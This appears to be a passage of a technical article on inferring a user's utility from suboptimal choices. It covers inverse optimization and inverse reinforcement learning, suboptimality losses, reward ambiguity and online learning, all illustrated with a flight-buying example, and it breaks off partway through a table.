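# Inferring a user's utility from suboptimal choices

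## The problem of reading a user's utility from imperfect choices

Utility inference is the attempt to work out what someone wants from what they choose. A learner, usually a computer program, observes a user's choices and looks for a utility function that would explain them. A utility function is a rule that scores each outcome by how good it is for the user. Economists know the idea as revealed preference, and operations researchers call it inverse optimization. In machine learning, it is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) when one choice leads to the next. *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, 2015) mentions several uses, including marketing, where an executive studies sales figures to understand shoppers, and transport planning, where traffic flows carry information about the routes passengers prefer.

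Inferring a user's utility from their choices is difficult mostly because people do not always pick the option that is best for them. A learner that assumes every choice is optimal will treat the user's mistakes as preferences. If it can instead dismiss some choices as mistakes, it needs a reason to dismiss those and not others.

### The forward problem and the inverse problem

In the forward problem, the user faces a situation s, such as today's fares and timetable, which determines the feasible set X(s) of options. The user picks the x in X(s) with the highest utility U(s, x). The learner observes the situation and the choice, and knows which options were available, but does not know U.

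*Inverse Optimization* (2021), a survey of the field, defines the inverse problem as finding the parameters of the forward problem that make a set of decisions exactly or approximately optimal. In practice, the learner starts from a family of candidate utilities, one for each value of a parameter θ, and looks for the θ that best explains the observed decisions. Early work tried to explain a single decision. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues use a history of situations and responses, and they look for a utility that also predicts what the user will do in new situations.

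The suboptimality gap of a choice is the utility of the best available option minus the utility of the option the user chose. The gap is zero for a perfect choice, and a user whose gap never exceeds δ is said to make δ-suboptimal choices. The learner cannot compute the gap because it does not know the user's true utility, but it can put a candidate utility into the same formula. The result is called the suboptimality loss, and much of inverse optimization relies on it.

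Even if a user always chooses the best option, more than one utility function fits their choices. Any strictly increasing transformation of U, such as doubling or cubing it, leaves the best option in every situation unchanged. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues conclude that a learner can never recover U itself from such data, only the set of best choices in each situation.

### A user who buys flights

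A user values an hour of her time at w dollars, where w is 30, but the learner does not know this value. The user chooses between a slow, cheap flight and a faster, more expensive one. Relative to the slow flight, the faster one is worth w times the hours saved, minus the extra fare. The learner watches three of these choices.

| Faster flight | Her choice | Implied, if the choice is optimal | Suboptimality gap at w = 30 |
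|---|---|---|---|
| 100 dollars more, saves 4 hours | Pays | w ≥ 25 | 0 |
| 80 dollars more, saves 2 hours | Declines | w ≤ 40 | 0 |
| 60 dollars more, saves 3 hours | Declines | w ≤ 20 | 30 dollars |

After two choices, the learner has correctly inferred that w lies between 25 and 40. The user then mistakenly turns down the flight, even though the airline asks for 60 dollars and the three hours are worth 90 dollars to her. No value of w now makes all three choices optimal.

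We cannot tell from the choices alone which one was the mistake. If we discard the third, w lies between 25 and 40. If we discard the first, the other two imply that w is at most 20, which undervalues her time by a third or more. Discarding the second does not help, because the first and third still conflict. To choose between discarding the first and discarding the third, a learner must assume something about how she errs.

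The clash can also be explained without supposing that the user made a mistake. Suppose the third fast flight leaves at five in the morning, and she would pay 40 dollars to avoid that. Declining is then the right choice for her. The learner found a contradiction only because it assumed that nothing but time and money matters to her. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that, in the standard model of sequential decisions, any behaviour in any environment is optimal under some reward function. A learner that allows every possible utility will therefore never identify a choice as a mistake. It will also learn little about the user, because it can explain each refusal by a new dislike.

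### Choices that come in sequence

Many decisions affect the choices a user has later. A booking for tonight determines which city she wakes up in, and so which flights she can take tomorrow. The standard model for such decisions is the Markov decision process. At each step the user is in a state, takes an action, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the state and the action. Each move brings a reward R, which corresponds to utility in a single choice. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards, so the total is R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ and so on. A policy is a rule that gives an action (or a probability for each action) in every state, and an optimal policy takes only actions that maximize the expected total.

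Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Two of their three algorithms assume that the learner knows the user's whole policy. The third needs only a finite set of observed paths, which is closer to what a learner would have in practice. All three assume that the user acts optimally, so the difficulty Ng and Russell encountered does not come from human error.

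To see the trouble, let the reward depend only on the state. Every action in a given state then earns the same immediate reward, and actions differ only in where they lead. It follows, as Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives, that the user's action is optimal exactly when the states it leads to are worth at least as much on average as the states any other action leads to. Write P for the table of transition probabilities under her policy, Pₐ for the same table if she took action a everywhere, and V for the list of state values under her policy. The condition is

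(P − Pₐ)V ≥ 0 for every action a, where V = (I − γP)⁻¹R.

These conditions are linear inequalities in R with zero on the right-hand side. If R satisfies them, so does any positive multiple of R, so they don't determine the scale of the reward. R = 0 also satisfies them, because every policy is optimal for a user who cares about nothing.

The flight example avoids both problems by measuring everything in dollars. If her utility is instead a × (hours saved) − b × (extra fare), with a and b both unknown, the first two choices restrict only the ratio of a to b, which must lie between 25 and 40. With the third choice added, the only solution is a = b = 0, which describes a user who minds neither delay nor expense. This is a known hazard in robotics, where the user is a person who demonstrates a task. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) warn in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*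 that when the demonstrator is suboptimal, a method that requires a reward under which the demonstrations are optimal may return the zero reward.

### Potential shaping

Potential shaping is a third kind of ambiguity, harder to spot than scale and the zero reward. It gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a move from s to s′. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

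Klassen (2016), in a lecture also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example with four states in a row and a goal at the right-hand end. Each step left or right has a reward of −1, except the last step into the goal, which has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. If every step to the right gets a bonus of 3, a step right has a reward of 2 and a step back has a reward of −1. An agent can then go back and forth forever, gaining 1 per round trip, without reaching the goal. If the bonus is instead the change in potential between states, with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four states and 9 for the goal, steps to the right still have a reward of 2, but steps back have a reward of −4. The round trip then totals −2, as it did without any bonus, and heading for the goal is again the best plan.

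The proof takes a few lines. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where the maximum runs over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets. What comes out is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q(s, a) − Φ(s) as its solution. Shaping has lowered every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), and so the best action is still the best.

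Potential shaping changes the rewards without changing which behavior is optimal. This was useful to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), who wanted to speed up training, but it is a problem for a learner that infers rewards from behavior. If the learner observes a user walking right to the goal, it cannot tell whether the user wants the goal and dislikes walking, or also enjoys each step to the right and hates each step back. Further observation in the same environment will not help. The 1999 paper also proved that potential shaping is the only added reward guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy whatever the transition probabilities are. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result to cases where certain facts about those probabilities are already known.

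In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) describe the full extent of this ambiguity. Two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when one can be turned into the other by positive scaling, potential shaping and redistributing reward among an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. Optimal behaviour constrains the reward even less than the full ranking would, because it shows the learner which policies are best but, except in very small problems, does not determine how the rest rank.

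When several rewards fit a user's choices, the ambiguity often doesn't matter in the environment where the learner observed them. If the learner knows every optimal action in every state, each reward that fits them leads to an optimal policy there. The harm comes when the learner uses the reward in a different environment. Suppose the user takes a connection that works nine times in ten. She might value arriving on time at 10 and arriving late at −10, for an average of 8, or she might value both at 8. Her behaviour is the same in either case. If the airline then gets worse and half the connections fail, the averages become 0 and 8. If a direct flight is worth 5, she should switch in the first case but not in the second. Skalse and Abate prove that the resulting error can be as large as their measure of distance between rewards allows, however small the change in transition probabilities.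 They prove that a change of discount factor can do the same, unless actions make no difference to where the user ends up.

Ng and Russell used a heuristic to choose among the many rewards that fit the observed policy. Their algorithms pick one that separates this policy from the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible, which a linear program can find quickly. The heuristic excludes the zero reward whenever a better separation exists, but it adds no evidence about the user. More varied observations do add evidence. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed, for a model in which the user's choices are partly random, that the ambiguity shrinks when the learner observes choices made with the same reward under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

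### Why the record and the utility disagree

All of that applies to a perfect user. For the flight buyer, too few utilities fit the choices. What the learner should do next depends on why the buyer made the third choice, which has at least three possible explanations.

The learner's data may contain measurement noise. Suppose the faster flight carried a 40-dollar baggage fee that the record omits. The user would then have had to pay 100 dollars more to save 3 hours, and she was right to decline. The corrected choice gives w ≤ 33.3, which is consistent with her other two choices.

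Or she may have made a mistake, because she misread the arrival time or was in a hurry. If she were offered the same flight ten times, she would usually take it, so more data will outweigh the mistake.

She may instead have a systematic bias. Suppose she values her time at 30 dollars an hour but counts only hours in the air, and half of the 3 hours saved would have come from a shorter layover. She counts a saving of an hour and a half, worth 45 dollars, so she declines to pay 60, and she will do the same each time. More data of this kind makes things worse, because a learner that expects random slips will grow steadily surer that her time is worth 20 dollars an hour or less. Skalse and Abate point out that two of the most common assumptions in IRL, that people discount the future at a constant rate and that they are neutral about risk, ignore biases or attitudes that behavioural scientists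 documented decades ago.

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues classify these imperfections a little differently. They group slips and limited reasoning together as bounded rationality, and they add model uncertainty, where the learner's family of utilities does not contain the true one (as with the five o'clock departure). They concede that a learner may easily confuse measurement noise with bounded rationality. Still, the difference matters for what the learner should predict. It should filter out measurement noise and predict the user's decision without it, but under bounded rationality it should predict the imperfect decision, because that is what the user will actually do.

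### What the learner is for

That advice makes sense for a learner used for prediction, but learners have other uses too, and much confusion in the subject comes from mixing these uses up. The flight buyer might get a fourth offer that saves 3 hours for 66 dollars more, or 22 dollars an hour.

An airline wants to predict whether a traveler who refused one flight will buy another. She probably will if the refusal was a slip, but she won't if she ignores layovers and the new flight is like the last one. In the second case, the airline can predict her choice without knowing what her time is really worth to her.

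An economist may want the utility itself, the 30 dollars, perhaps to work out what a faster airport would be worth to her. This is the most demanding aim, and the ambiguities described in the previous sections matter most for it.

To act well for her, an assistant that books on her behalf needs to know only whether she is above or below 22. Estimates of 25 and 40 both lead it to book the flight, which leaves her 24 dollars better off, while an estimate of 20 leads it to pass. A rough estimate of her utility is therefore enough until an offer's break-even point falls between the estimate and her true value. Sometimes the assistant needs even less information. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the demonstrator's, by the demonstrator's own unknown reward, even if the learner never recovers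 that reward. But matching the demonstrator's performance is a modest target when she turns down a flight she ought to take.

### The competing assumptions

Researchers disagree about what the learner should assume about the user's errors. Some assume only that the errors stay within a bound, and look for the utility under which her choices come closest to optimal. Others treat the errors as noise, most often with the Boltzmann model, in which the user picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × utility), so that large mistakes are rarer than small ones. A third group models particular biases known from psychology, and some hope to avoid this by comparing several people who err in different ways. Armstrong and Mindermann challenged all these approaches in 2018, arguing that choices alone, even with a preference for simple explanations, cannot separate what a person wants from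 how she errs. How much this matters depends partly on how real people err, and partly on the mathematical question of how sensitive the inference is, since a slightly wrong assumption about the user might do little harm or might ruin the inferred utility. An assistant also still has to decide whether to book the 60-dollar flight that the user has just turned down.

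## Fitting a utility under which the observed choices are nearly optimal

The least demanding of the competing assumptions is that the user's mistakes lose her little utility. A learner that relies on it needs a list of the options she had, a family of candidate utilities, and a way to find the best option under each candidate. It does not need to know how likely each mistake is or why she makes it. A correct bound on the utility she loses covers even a systematic bias. The approach also often takes little compute, because fitting the utility tends to be a convex optimization problem, in which a solution that no small change can improve is the best solution overall.

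### Exact optimality, and what one slip does to it

Early work demanded more. Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, describe the usual starting point, an inverse linear program that Ahuja and Orlin published in 2001. The user maximizes a weighted sum θ·x of the quantities in her decision x, subject to linear limits Ax ≤ b. The learner knows the limits, sees one decision, and has a prior guess θ⁰ at her weights. It looks for the weights closest to that guess that make the decision optimal:

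minimize ‖θ − θ⁰‖ over θ and y, subject to θ = Aᵀy, y ≥ 0, and yᵢ = 0 for every limit i that x leaves slack.

Each number in y is the value of loosening one limit, measured as what the user would gain if that limit loosened by one unit. A limit with room to spare has a value of zero. By the duality theorem of linear programming, x is optimal exactly when such values exist. All the conditions are linear in θ and y, so if the learner measures distance by summing absolute differences, the inverse problem is also a linear program.

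Optimality is a hard constraint here, so one θ has to satisfy the conditions for every decision, and a single mistake by the user can make that impossible. Suppose the flight buyer's utility is (w × hours saved − extra fare) × x, where x is 1 if she takes the faster flight and 0 if she doesn't. No value of w makes both her 100-dollar purchase and her 60-dollar refusal optimal, so the program has no solution and the learner doesn't get even a rough estimate of w.

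A small mistake can also distort what we infer from a single decision. If a shopper with a linear utility buys some of each of two goods and leaves a few dollars unspent, every constraint is slack. Every Lagrange multiplier is then zero, and the only weights that explain her basket are θ = 0.

### Four measures of a near miss

The remedy is to replace the hard constraint with a loss, which is zero when a choice is optimal under the candidate utility and positive otherwise. The learner then picks the candidate utility with the smallest average loss. Most of the literature uses one of four losses. In the table, x is the observed choice, y ranges over the available options, and ∇U is the gradient of the candidate utility (its slope in each direction).

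| Loss | What it measures | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| KKT loss | How badly x violates the price conditions, under the most favourable prices | Violation of the gradient condition plus violation of the slackness condition |
| First-order loss | The gain that the slope of utility at x seems to promise | max over y of ∇U(x)·(y − x) |
| Suboptimality loss | The utility that x gives up | max over y of U(y) − U(x) |
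| Predictability loss | The squared distance from x to the nearest choice that the candidate predicts | min over predicted y of ‖x − y‖² |

The initials stand for Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, whose conditions extend the price conditions above to other convex problems. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues argue for the suboptimality loss, partly because it has a direct meaning. In the flight example, the loss is an amount in dollars.

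They also proved an inequality that puts three of the losses in order. Suppose the options form a convex set and the candidate utility is concave, with

U(y) ≤ U(x) + ∇U(x)·(y − x) − (γ/2)‖y − x‖² for all options x and y.

The number γ ≥ 0 says how sharply utility curves, and it is zero for a linear utility. Then

first-order loss ≥ suboptimality loss ≥ (γ/2) × predictability loss.

The left-hand inequality follows from dropping the last term of the condition, moving U(x) to the left, and maximizing both sides over y. The right-hand inequality follows from applying the condition at the candidate's best option x*, with y set to the observed choice x. U cannot increase in any available direction from x*, so ∇U(x*)·(x − x*) is at most zero. The condition then gives U(x*) − U(x) ≥ (γ/2)‖x − x*‖², as claimed.

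Suppose a thermostat can be set from 70 to 76 degrees and the candidate utility is −(x − 72)², so that γ = 2. If the user sets it to 74, the suboptimality loss and the predictability loss are both 4. The first-order loss is 16, because the slope at 74 is −4 and a straight line with that slope keeps rising as the setting drops to 70, even though the utility peaks at 72.

If the candidate utility is strongly concave, a small suboptimality loss guarantees that it predicts a choice close to the user's. This guarantee doesn't hold for linear utilities. For example, a user who is almost indifferent between two flights may take either, so the prediction can be completely wrong even when the loss is only a few cents.

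Even when the goal is prediction, the predictability loss is hard to minimize directly because it is flat between jumps, which leaves an algorithm no slope to follow. For the flight buyer, it counts wrong predictions: one if w is below 20 or between 25 and 40, and two if w is between 20 and 25 or above 40. It also can't settle whether the purchase or the refusal was the mistake, since either explanation gives one wrong prediction. The suboptimality loss, by contrast, is convex in θ whenever utility is linear in θ, because the value of the best option is then a maximum of linear functions.

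The argument also holds when the options come in whole units. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) therefore uses the suboptimality loss to learn models of expert decisions in which some variables must be integers.

### The flight buyer's three choices

Under a candidate w, the 100-dollar purchase has a suboptimality loss of 100 − 4w when w is below 25. The 80-dollar refusal has a loss of 2w − 80 when w is above 40, and the 60-dollar refusal has a loss of 3w − 60 when w is above 20. Each loss is zero outside its range. The total loss is smallest at w = 25, where it is 15 dollars, so the learner's estimate is 25.

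Without the mistaken refusal, every w from 25 to 40 would have had a total loss of zero. The refusal adds a loss that grows with w, which breaks the tie and pulls the estimate down to 25. At w = 25 the refusal is a 15-dollar mistake, which the learner accepts because at w = 20 the purchase would have been a 20-dollar mistake. Her mistake actually cost 30 dollars, so the true w has twice the total loss of the estimate, and the learner rejects it because it makes her look less rational. The method needs no probabilities, but adding up losses still assumes that small mistakes are more plausible than large ones.

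The estimate also depends on how the learner combines the losses. If it adds up their squares, the estimate moves to 23.2, because squaring makes one large loss worse than two moderate ones.

### Allowing for a known amount of error

If the learner knows that the user's choices are δ-suboptimal, it should not penalize losses below δ at all. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues define the bounded rationality loss as the part of the suboptimality loss that exceeds δ:

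max(suboptimality loss − δ, 0).

The learner now gets a set of utilities with zero loss instead of a single best fit. With δ = 30, the dollar cost of the flight buyer's actual mistake, her purchase requires 100 − 4w ≤ 30 and her 60-dollar refusal requires 3w − 60 ≤ 30, so w lies between 17.5 and 30. The true value is at the edge of this set. The set would contain the true value for any pattern of mistakes that each cost 30 dollars or less, including her habit of ignoring layovers, if that was the cause.

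Allowing for nearly optimal choices gives a wide interval of estimates, and more offers of the same kind may never narrow it. Higher stakes help, provided that her mistakes do not grow with them, because an offer that saves h hours leaves a slack of δ/h in the estimate. That slack is 10 dollars an hour when the offer saves 3 hours and 1 dollar an hour when it saves 30.

δ is usually unknown. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues suggest estimating it together with θ, by finding the smallest δ for which some candidate θ makes every choice within δ of optimal. This minimizes the largest suboptimality loss, and it is a convex problem under the usual conditions. For the flight buyer, the two competing losses are equal when 100 − 4w = 3w − 60, which gives w ≈ 22.9 and δ ≈ 8.6 dollars.

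That is less than a third of her actual slip. If the true utility is among the candidates, it explains every choice with δ equal to her largest actual slip, so the smallest workable δ cannot be larger than that and will often be smaller. Joint estimation therefore tends to underestimate the user's slips. A learner that rounded 8.6 up to 10 would infer that w lies between 22.5 and 23.3, a narrow range that excludes the true value.

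| What the learner minimizes or assumes | Inferred w, dollars per hour (true value 30) |
|---|---|
| Fewest wrong predictions | Below 20, or 25 to 40 |
| Smallest total suboptimality loss | 25 |
| Smallest total of squared losses | 23.2 |
| Smallest δ that explains every choice | 22.9, with δ = 8.6 |
| δ = 30, her actual worst slip | 17.5 to 30 |
| δ = 10 | 22.5 to 23.3 |

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues limit joint estimation of δ and the utility to cases where there is no measurement noise and the candidate utilities include the true one. Otherwise δ also includes errors from the noise or the missing candidate, and a baggage fee missing from the record would count as irrationality.

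### Protection against small samples

A learner with few observations can fit the accidents of its sample. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues address this with distributionally robust optimization, which fits the utility to a whole neighbourhood of the data. They treat the N observed pairs of situation and choice as a probability distribution with weight 1/N on each pair. The neighbourhood contains every distribution within a Wasserstein distance ε of it. In its simplest form, this distance is the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. The learner then solves

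minimize over θ the maximum, over all distributions Q in the neighbourhood, of the risk of the loss under Q.

The risk can be the average loss or the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average loss over only the worst cases, such as the worst tenth.

Suppose that measurement noise shifts the true distribution by at most ε₀, and that extreme observations are rare enough that the distance from the noisy distribution to the sample stays below some ε_N with probability 1 − β. The distance from the true distribution to the sample is then below ε₀ + ε_N with the same probability. If ε is at least ε₀ + ε_N, the neighbourhood contains the true distribution with that probability, and the worst-case risk that the learner computed is an upper bound on its risk in new situations. By the inequality between the losses, 2/γ times this worst-case risk is an upper bound on the predictability loss.

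In practice the guarantee is weak. When a situation takes m numbers to describe and a choice takes n, ε_N shrinks roughly as N^(−1/(m + n)) for the simplest Wasserstein distance. In their largest experiment with linear utilities, m and n are both 50, so halving ε_N would take about 2¹⁰⁰ times as much data. They instead choose ε by cross-validation, keeping the value that works best on held-out observations, but the theorem does not cover that choice.

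When utilities are linear, the robust problem with the suboptimality loss is exactly equivalent to a convex program. When they are quadratic, even evaluating the worst case for a fixed θ is NP-hard, so most computer scientists believe no fast general method for it exists. The learner can instead solve a convex program that may overstate the risk.

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues tested the robust method on simulated users who chose haphazardly among options within 1 unit of the best, with ten observations for training. At m = n = 50, its average suboptimality on new situations was 0.54, against 0.62 for an estimator that minimizes the first-order loss. In smaller problems they also tried minimizing the predictability loss directly. The solver found no feasible solution once there were more than ten observations, and when it did find one, the robust method still predicted better than that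 solution. They conclude that making the method robust may help more than using the correct loss.

The results were more mixed when they gave the learner δ and used it to predict the users' imperfect choices. With the bounded rationality loss, the robust method again had the lower suboptimality, 0.12 against 0.17, but the first-order estimator, which did not use δ, usually predicted the choices slightly better.

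### Noise in the record

For some of these losses, more data doesn't fix a poor estimate. An estimator is consistent if it converges to the true value as observations accumulate. Aswani and colleagues proved that two earlier methods, both of which minimize squared violations, are inconsistent when the recorded choices contain noise. These are the KKT method that Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd proposed in 2011 and the first-order method that Bertsimas, Gupta and Paschalidis published in 2015.

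The proof is a counterexample. A user picks x between 0 and 10 to maximize (θ + u)x − x², where u describes the situation and the true θ is 10. Her best choice is the smaller of (θ + u)/2 and 10. Half the time u is 0 and she chooses 5, and half the time u is 20 and she chooses 10. Each choice is recorded as 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability, so the learner sees 4 or 6 when u = 0, and 9 or 11 when u = 20.

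When u = 20, every candidate θ from 0 to 10 predicts a choice of 10, so the predictability loss on these records is the same for all candidates. The estimate therefore depends only on the 4 and the 6, which average 5 and give θ = 10. Under the first-order loss, the 9 looks like a forgone gain. The slope of utility at 9 is θ + 2, so the learner can shrink this apparent mistake by lowering θ. With unlimited data, the first-order method converges to about 9.84 and the KKT method to about 6.59.

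Aswani and colleagues explain that the noise changes the recorded choice, while these methods measure utility and violated constraints. This mismatch matters most when the best choice lies on the boundary of what the constraints allow, as nearly all best choices do in linear problems.

The bad estimate in this example depends on the squaring. Without it, the suboptimality losses for the 9 and the 11 are θ + 1 and 1 − θ, so θ cancels from their sum and the estimate is 10. But this requires a recorded 11, which a recording error can produce but the user cannot, because it is above the maximum. If she sometimes slips to 9 but never goes above 10, the learner sees a 10 in place of the 11, and minimizing the total suboptimality loss gives θ = 9 however many choices it observes.

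The assumption behind the positive results also calls for caution. To show convergence to the true θ, Aswani and colleagues assume that the noise averages to zero and is independent of the situation. They list bounded rationality among its possible sources, but a user whose best option lies at a limit can only err in one direction, so those errors do not average to zero. Their theorem also does not guarantee convergence when the user has a systematic bias, such as ignoring layovers.

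Under that assumption, and if different values of θ lead to different choices often enough, they proved that minimizing the average predictability loss is consistent. They also proved that it is NP-hard. The proof starts from a problem known to be hard, which is to find three lists a, b and c whose products aᵢbⱼcₖ are as close as possible to the entries of a given three-dimensional array. They construct a user whose best choice in situation (i, j, k) is aᵢbⱼcₖ and treat the array's entries as her recorded choices. Finding the best-fitting utility would then solve the array problem.

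They offer two ways around this. One is to try a fine grid of values for θ, which is practical for up to about five parameters. The other is to smooth the record by averaging the choices made in similar situations, then minimize the suboptimality of the smoothed choices. This second method can be used with many parameters. It works because the averaging removes most of the noise before the learner measures any utility.

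| Test by Aswani and colleagues, 1,000 observations | Their method | KKT | First-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear utility, 1 parameter: error in θ | 0.0009 | 0.817 | 0.478 |
| Logarithmic utility, 100 parameters: error in θ | 2.72 | 17.81 | 8.19 |
| Thermostat: squared prediction error | 1.31 | 2.22 | 2.21 |

The first two rows use simulated users with the assumed kind of noise, and smoothing's advantage there depends on having many observations. With only ten observations of a ten-parameter quadratic utility, the KKT method had a slightly lower error than smoothing (2.26 against 2.46).

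The thermostat data come from a building on the Berkeley campus, where occupants could change the setting of one thermostat through a web application. Aswani and colleagues modelled each setting as a compromise between saving energy, which favours 76 degrees, and a comfortable temperature that rises with the temperature outside. They tested the fitted utilities on 14,500 held-out settings. The typical error fell from about 1.5 degrees to about 1.1, and the grid method did better with 10 observations than its rivals with 1,000. This is good evidence about prediction, but it cannot confirm that the inferred trade-off is the one the occupants care about, because nobody knows their true utility.

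### Losses for suboptimal data since 2025

*Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (2026) explicitly links losses to errors. If the user finds the best option and noise then perturbs the record of it, the matching loss is a distance such as the predictability loss. If the error enters through the objective, the matching loss is the suboptimality loss. Choosing a loss therefore implies an assumption about where the errors come from, even without an explicit probability model.

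Li, Wu and Mao (2025), in *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization*, look for a loss that is as easy to minimize as the suboptimality loss and nearly as reliable under noise as the distance loss. They subtract a small curved penalty λΩ(x), such as λ‖x‖², from the candidate utility and use the suboptimality loss of this penalized utility. The penalty makes the predicted choice change smoothly with θ. For a linear utility whose weights are θ itself, the slope of the loss is the predicted choice minus the observed one, so the learner adjusts θ until the two agree on average. They prove that a small value of this loss keeps the distance between predicted and true choices small, apart from an error that fades as λ goes to zero. They also assume zero-mean noise.

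In one simulation with 1,000 observations, Li and colleagues' method had an error in θ of 0.38, against 2.59 for the smoothing method of Aswani and colleagues and more than 4.5 for the KKT and first-order methods. In another simulation, the estimates from all three rival methods drifted towards θ = 0. In a test on two years of Uber travel times in Los Angeles, the travel costs Li and colleagues inferred led to routes 0.84% worse than the best, compared with 3.3% for the closest rival. The fit took 11 seconds instead of several minutes. The "observed" routes in this test were shortest paths that Li and colleagues computed from the travel times, so the result is little evidence about human drivers.

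If the penalty Ω is the negative entropy of a probability distribution over the options, the loss is proportional to the negative log-likelihood of the user's choices under this approach's main competitor, the Boltzmann model, with β = 1/λ.

Other recent work extends the suboptimality loss to new settings. *Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions* (2025) drops the assumption that the learner knows the user's constraints, and penalizes infeasibility and suboptimality separately. Such a learner could consider the possibility that the 60-dollar flight was sold out. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (2026) handles several users whose choices affect one another. Its loss is the sum of what each user could gain by changing only their own choice. In simulated competition between firms, this loss was much more robust to noise than existing methods.

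Kitaoka (2026), in *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, questions the aim of explaining suboptimal choices. When choices are suboptimal, even the true weights have a positive suboptimality loss, and minimizing that loss produces what Kitaoka calls compromise weights, like the 25 dollars an hour in the flight example. Kitaoka instead looks for weights whose best option is at least as good as the user's choice in every component. The new loss is the value of the best option overall minus the value of the best option that matches or beats the user's choice in every component.

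In a simulated knapsack problem (packing items under a capacity limit), Kitaoka randomly removed items from optimal choices to make them worse. Two versions of the new method found suitable weights in at least 76% of trials at every problem size, while methods using the suboptimality loss did so in at most 16%. Across five problems and three optimization algorithms, the new loss did better in 14 of 15 comparisons.

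However, randomly removed items are pure waste, the kind of mistake this method handles best. The weights it finds may also differ from the user's. Kitaoka proves that for one well-behaved class of problems, equal weights on everything satisfy the criterion, whatever the user values. The flight buyer lost three hours by refusing the faster flight but saved 60 dollars. No other option was at least as good on both counts, so her mistake was not pure waste. For her, the new loss equals the suboptimality loss, and the estimate is again 25.

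## Recommending as well as the user chooses, without recovering the utility

The fitting methods that returned a single figure undervalued the flight buyer's time, but an assistant can often book the right flight with a rough estimate. One branch of inverse optimization therefore aims for recommendations that are, in total, about as good for the user as her own choices, rather than trying to recover the utility. Researchers call it online inverse linear optimization. "Online" means the learner must recommend something before it sees each choice, and "linear" means the utility is a weighted sum.

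### The protocol and the benchmark

Each option is a list of n numbers, such as hours saved and extra fare, and the user has a hidden weight for each. Her weights θ* never change, which leaves out users who are still learning what they like. In each round t, from 1 to T:

1. The learner holds an estimate θₜ of her weights, based on earlier rounds.
2. A set of options Xₜ arrives, and the learner recommends rₜ, the option with the highest score θₜ·x.
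3. The user picks xₜ from the same set, and the learner sees her pick.

The regret is the total utility she would lose by following the recommendations instead of her own choices:

R_T = sum over t of θ*·(xₜ − rₜ).

The learner never observes any term of this sum. The guarantees hold even if an adversary selects the options. Most results give only the regret's order of growth, written O(·), which leaves out constant factors.

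### Learning from disagreements

For a candidate θ, the suboptimality loss of the user's choice is ℓₜ(θ) = max over x in Xₜ of θ·x − θ·xₜ, which is convex in θ. Its slope at the current estimate is simply the recommended option minus the observed one. To see why, note that rₜ is one of the available options, so ℓₜ(θ) ≥ θ·(rₜ − xₜ) for every θ. At θₜ the two sides are equal, because rₜ is the best option under θₜ. It follows that

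ℓₜ(θ) ≥ ℓₜ(θₜ) + (θ − θₜ)·(rₜ − xₜ).

This makes rₜ − xₜ a subgradient, the slope of a straight line that touches the loss at θₜ and never rises above it. The learner gets this slope without extra work once it has worked out what to recommend.

In 2017, Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider used this slope for online gradient descent. After each round, the learner subtracts η(rₜ − xₜ) from its estimate, where η is a step size. If the result falls outside the set of allowed weights, the learner moves it back in. The update shifts the estimate toward what the user chose and away from what the learner recommended.

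The analysis, which Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, summarize, starts by replacing the regret with something larger that the learner can control. Let

zₜ = (θₜ − θ*)·(rₜ − xₜ), and let Z_T be the sum of the zₜ.

Z_T equals R_T plus the sum of θₜ·(rₜ − xₜ). Each term in that sum is at least zero because rₜ is the best option under θₜ, so R_T ≤ Z_T.

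Now consider the squared distance between the estimate and θ*. Each step changes it by at most −2ηzₜ + η²K², where K is the largest distance between two options in a round. The distance starts at no more than D, the diameter of the set of allowed weights, and its square cannot fall below zero. Adding up the rounds gives

Z_T ≤ D²/(2η) + ηK²T/2,

and the step size η = D/(K√T) makes the right-hand side DK√T. The average regret per round is then at most DK/√T, which goes to zero.

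This argument doesn't assume that the user chose well, so it covers every user, including one who picks at random. In the flight buyer's case, suppose the assistant starts with an estimate of 22 dollars an hour and uses a step size of 0.5. Each disagreement then moves the estimate by half a dollar for every hour at stake.

| Faster flight | Estimate | Recommendation | Her choice | Regret in dollars | New estimate |
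|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 dollars more, saves 4 hours | 22 | Decline | Pays | 20 | 24 |
| 80 dollars more, saves 2 hours | 24 | Decline | Declines | 0 | 24 |
| 60 dollars more, saves 3 hours | 24 | Pay | Declines | −30 | 22.5 |

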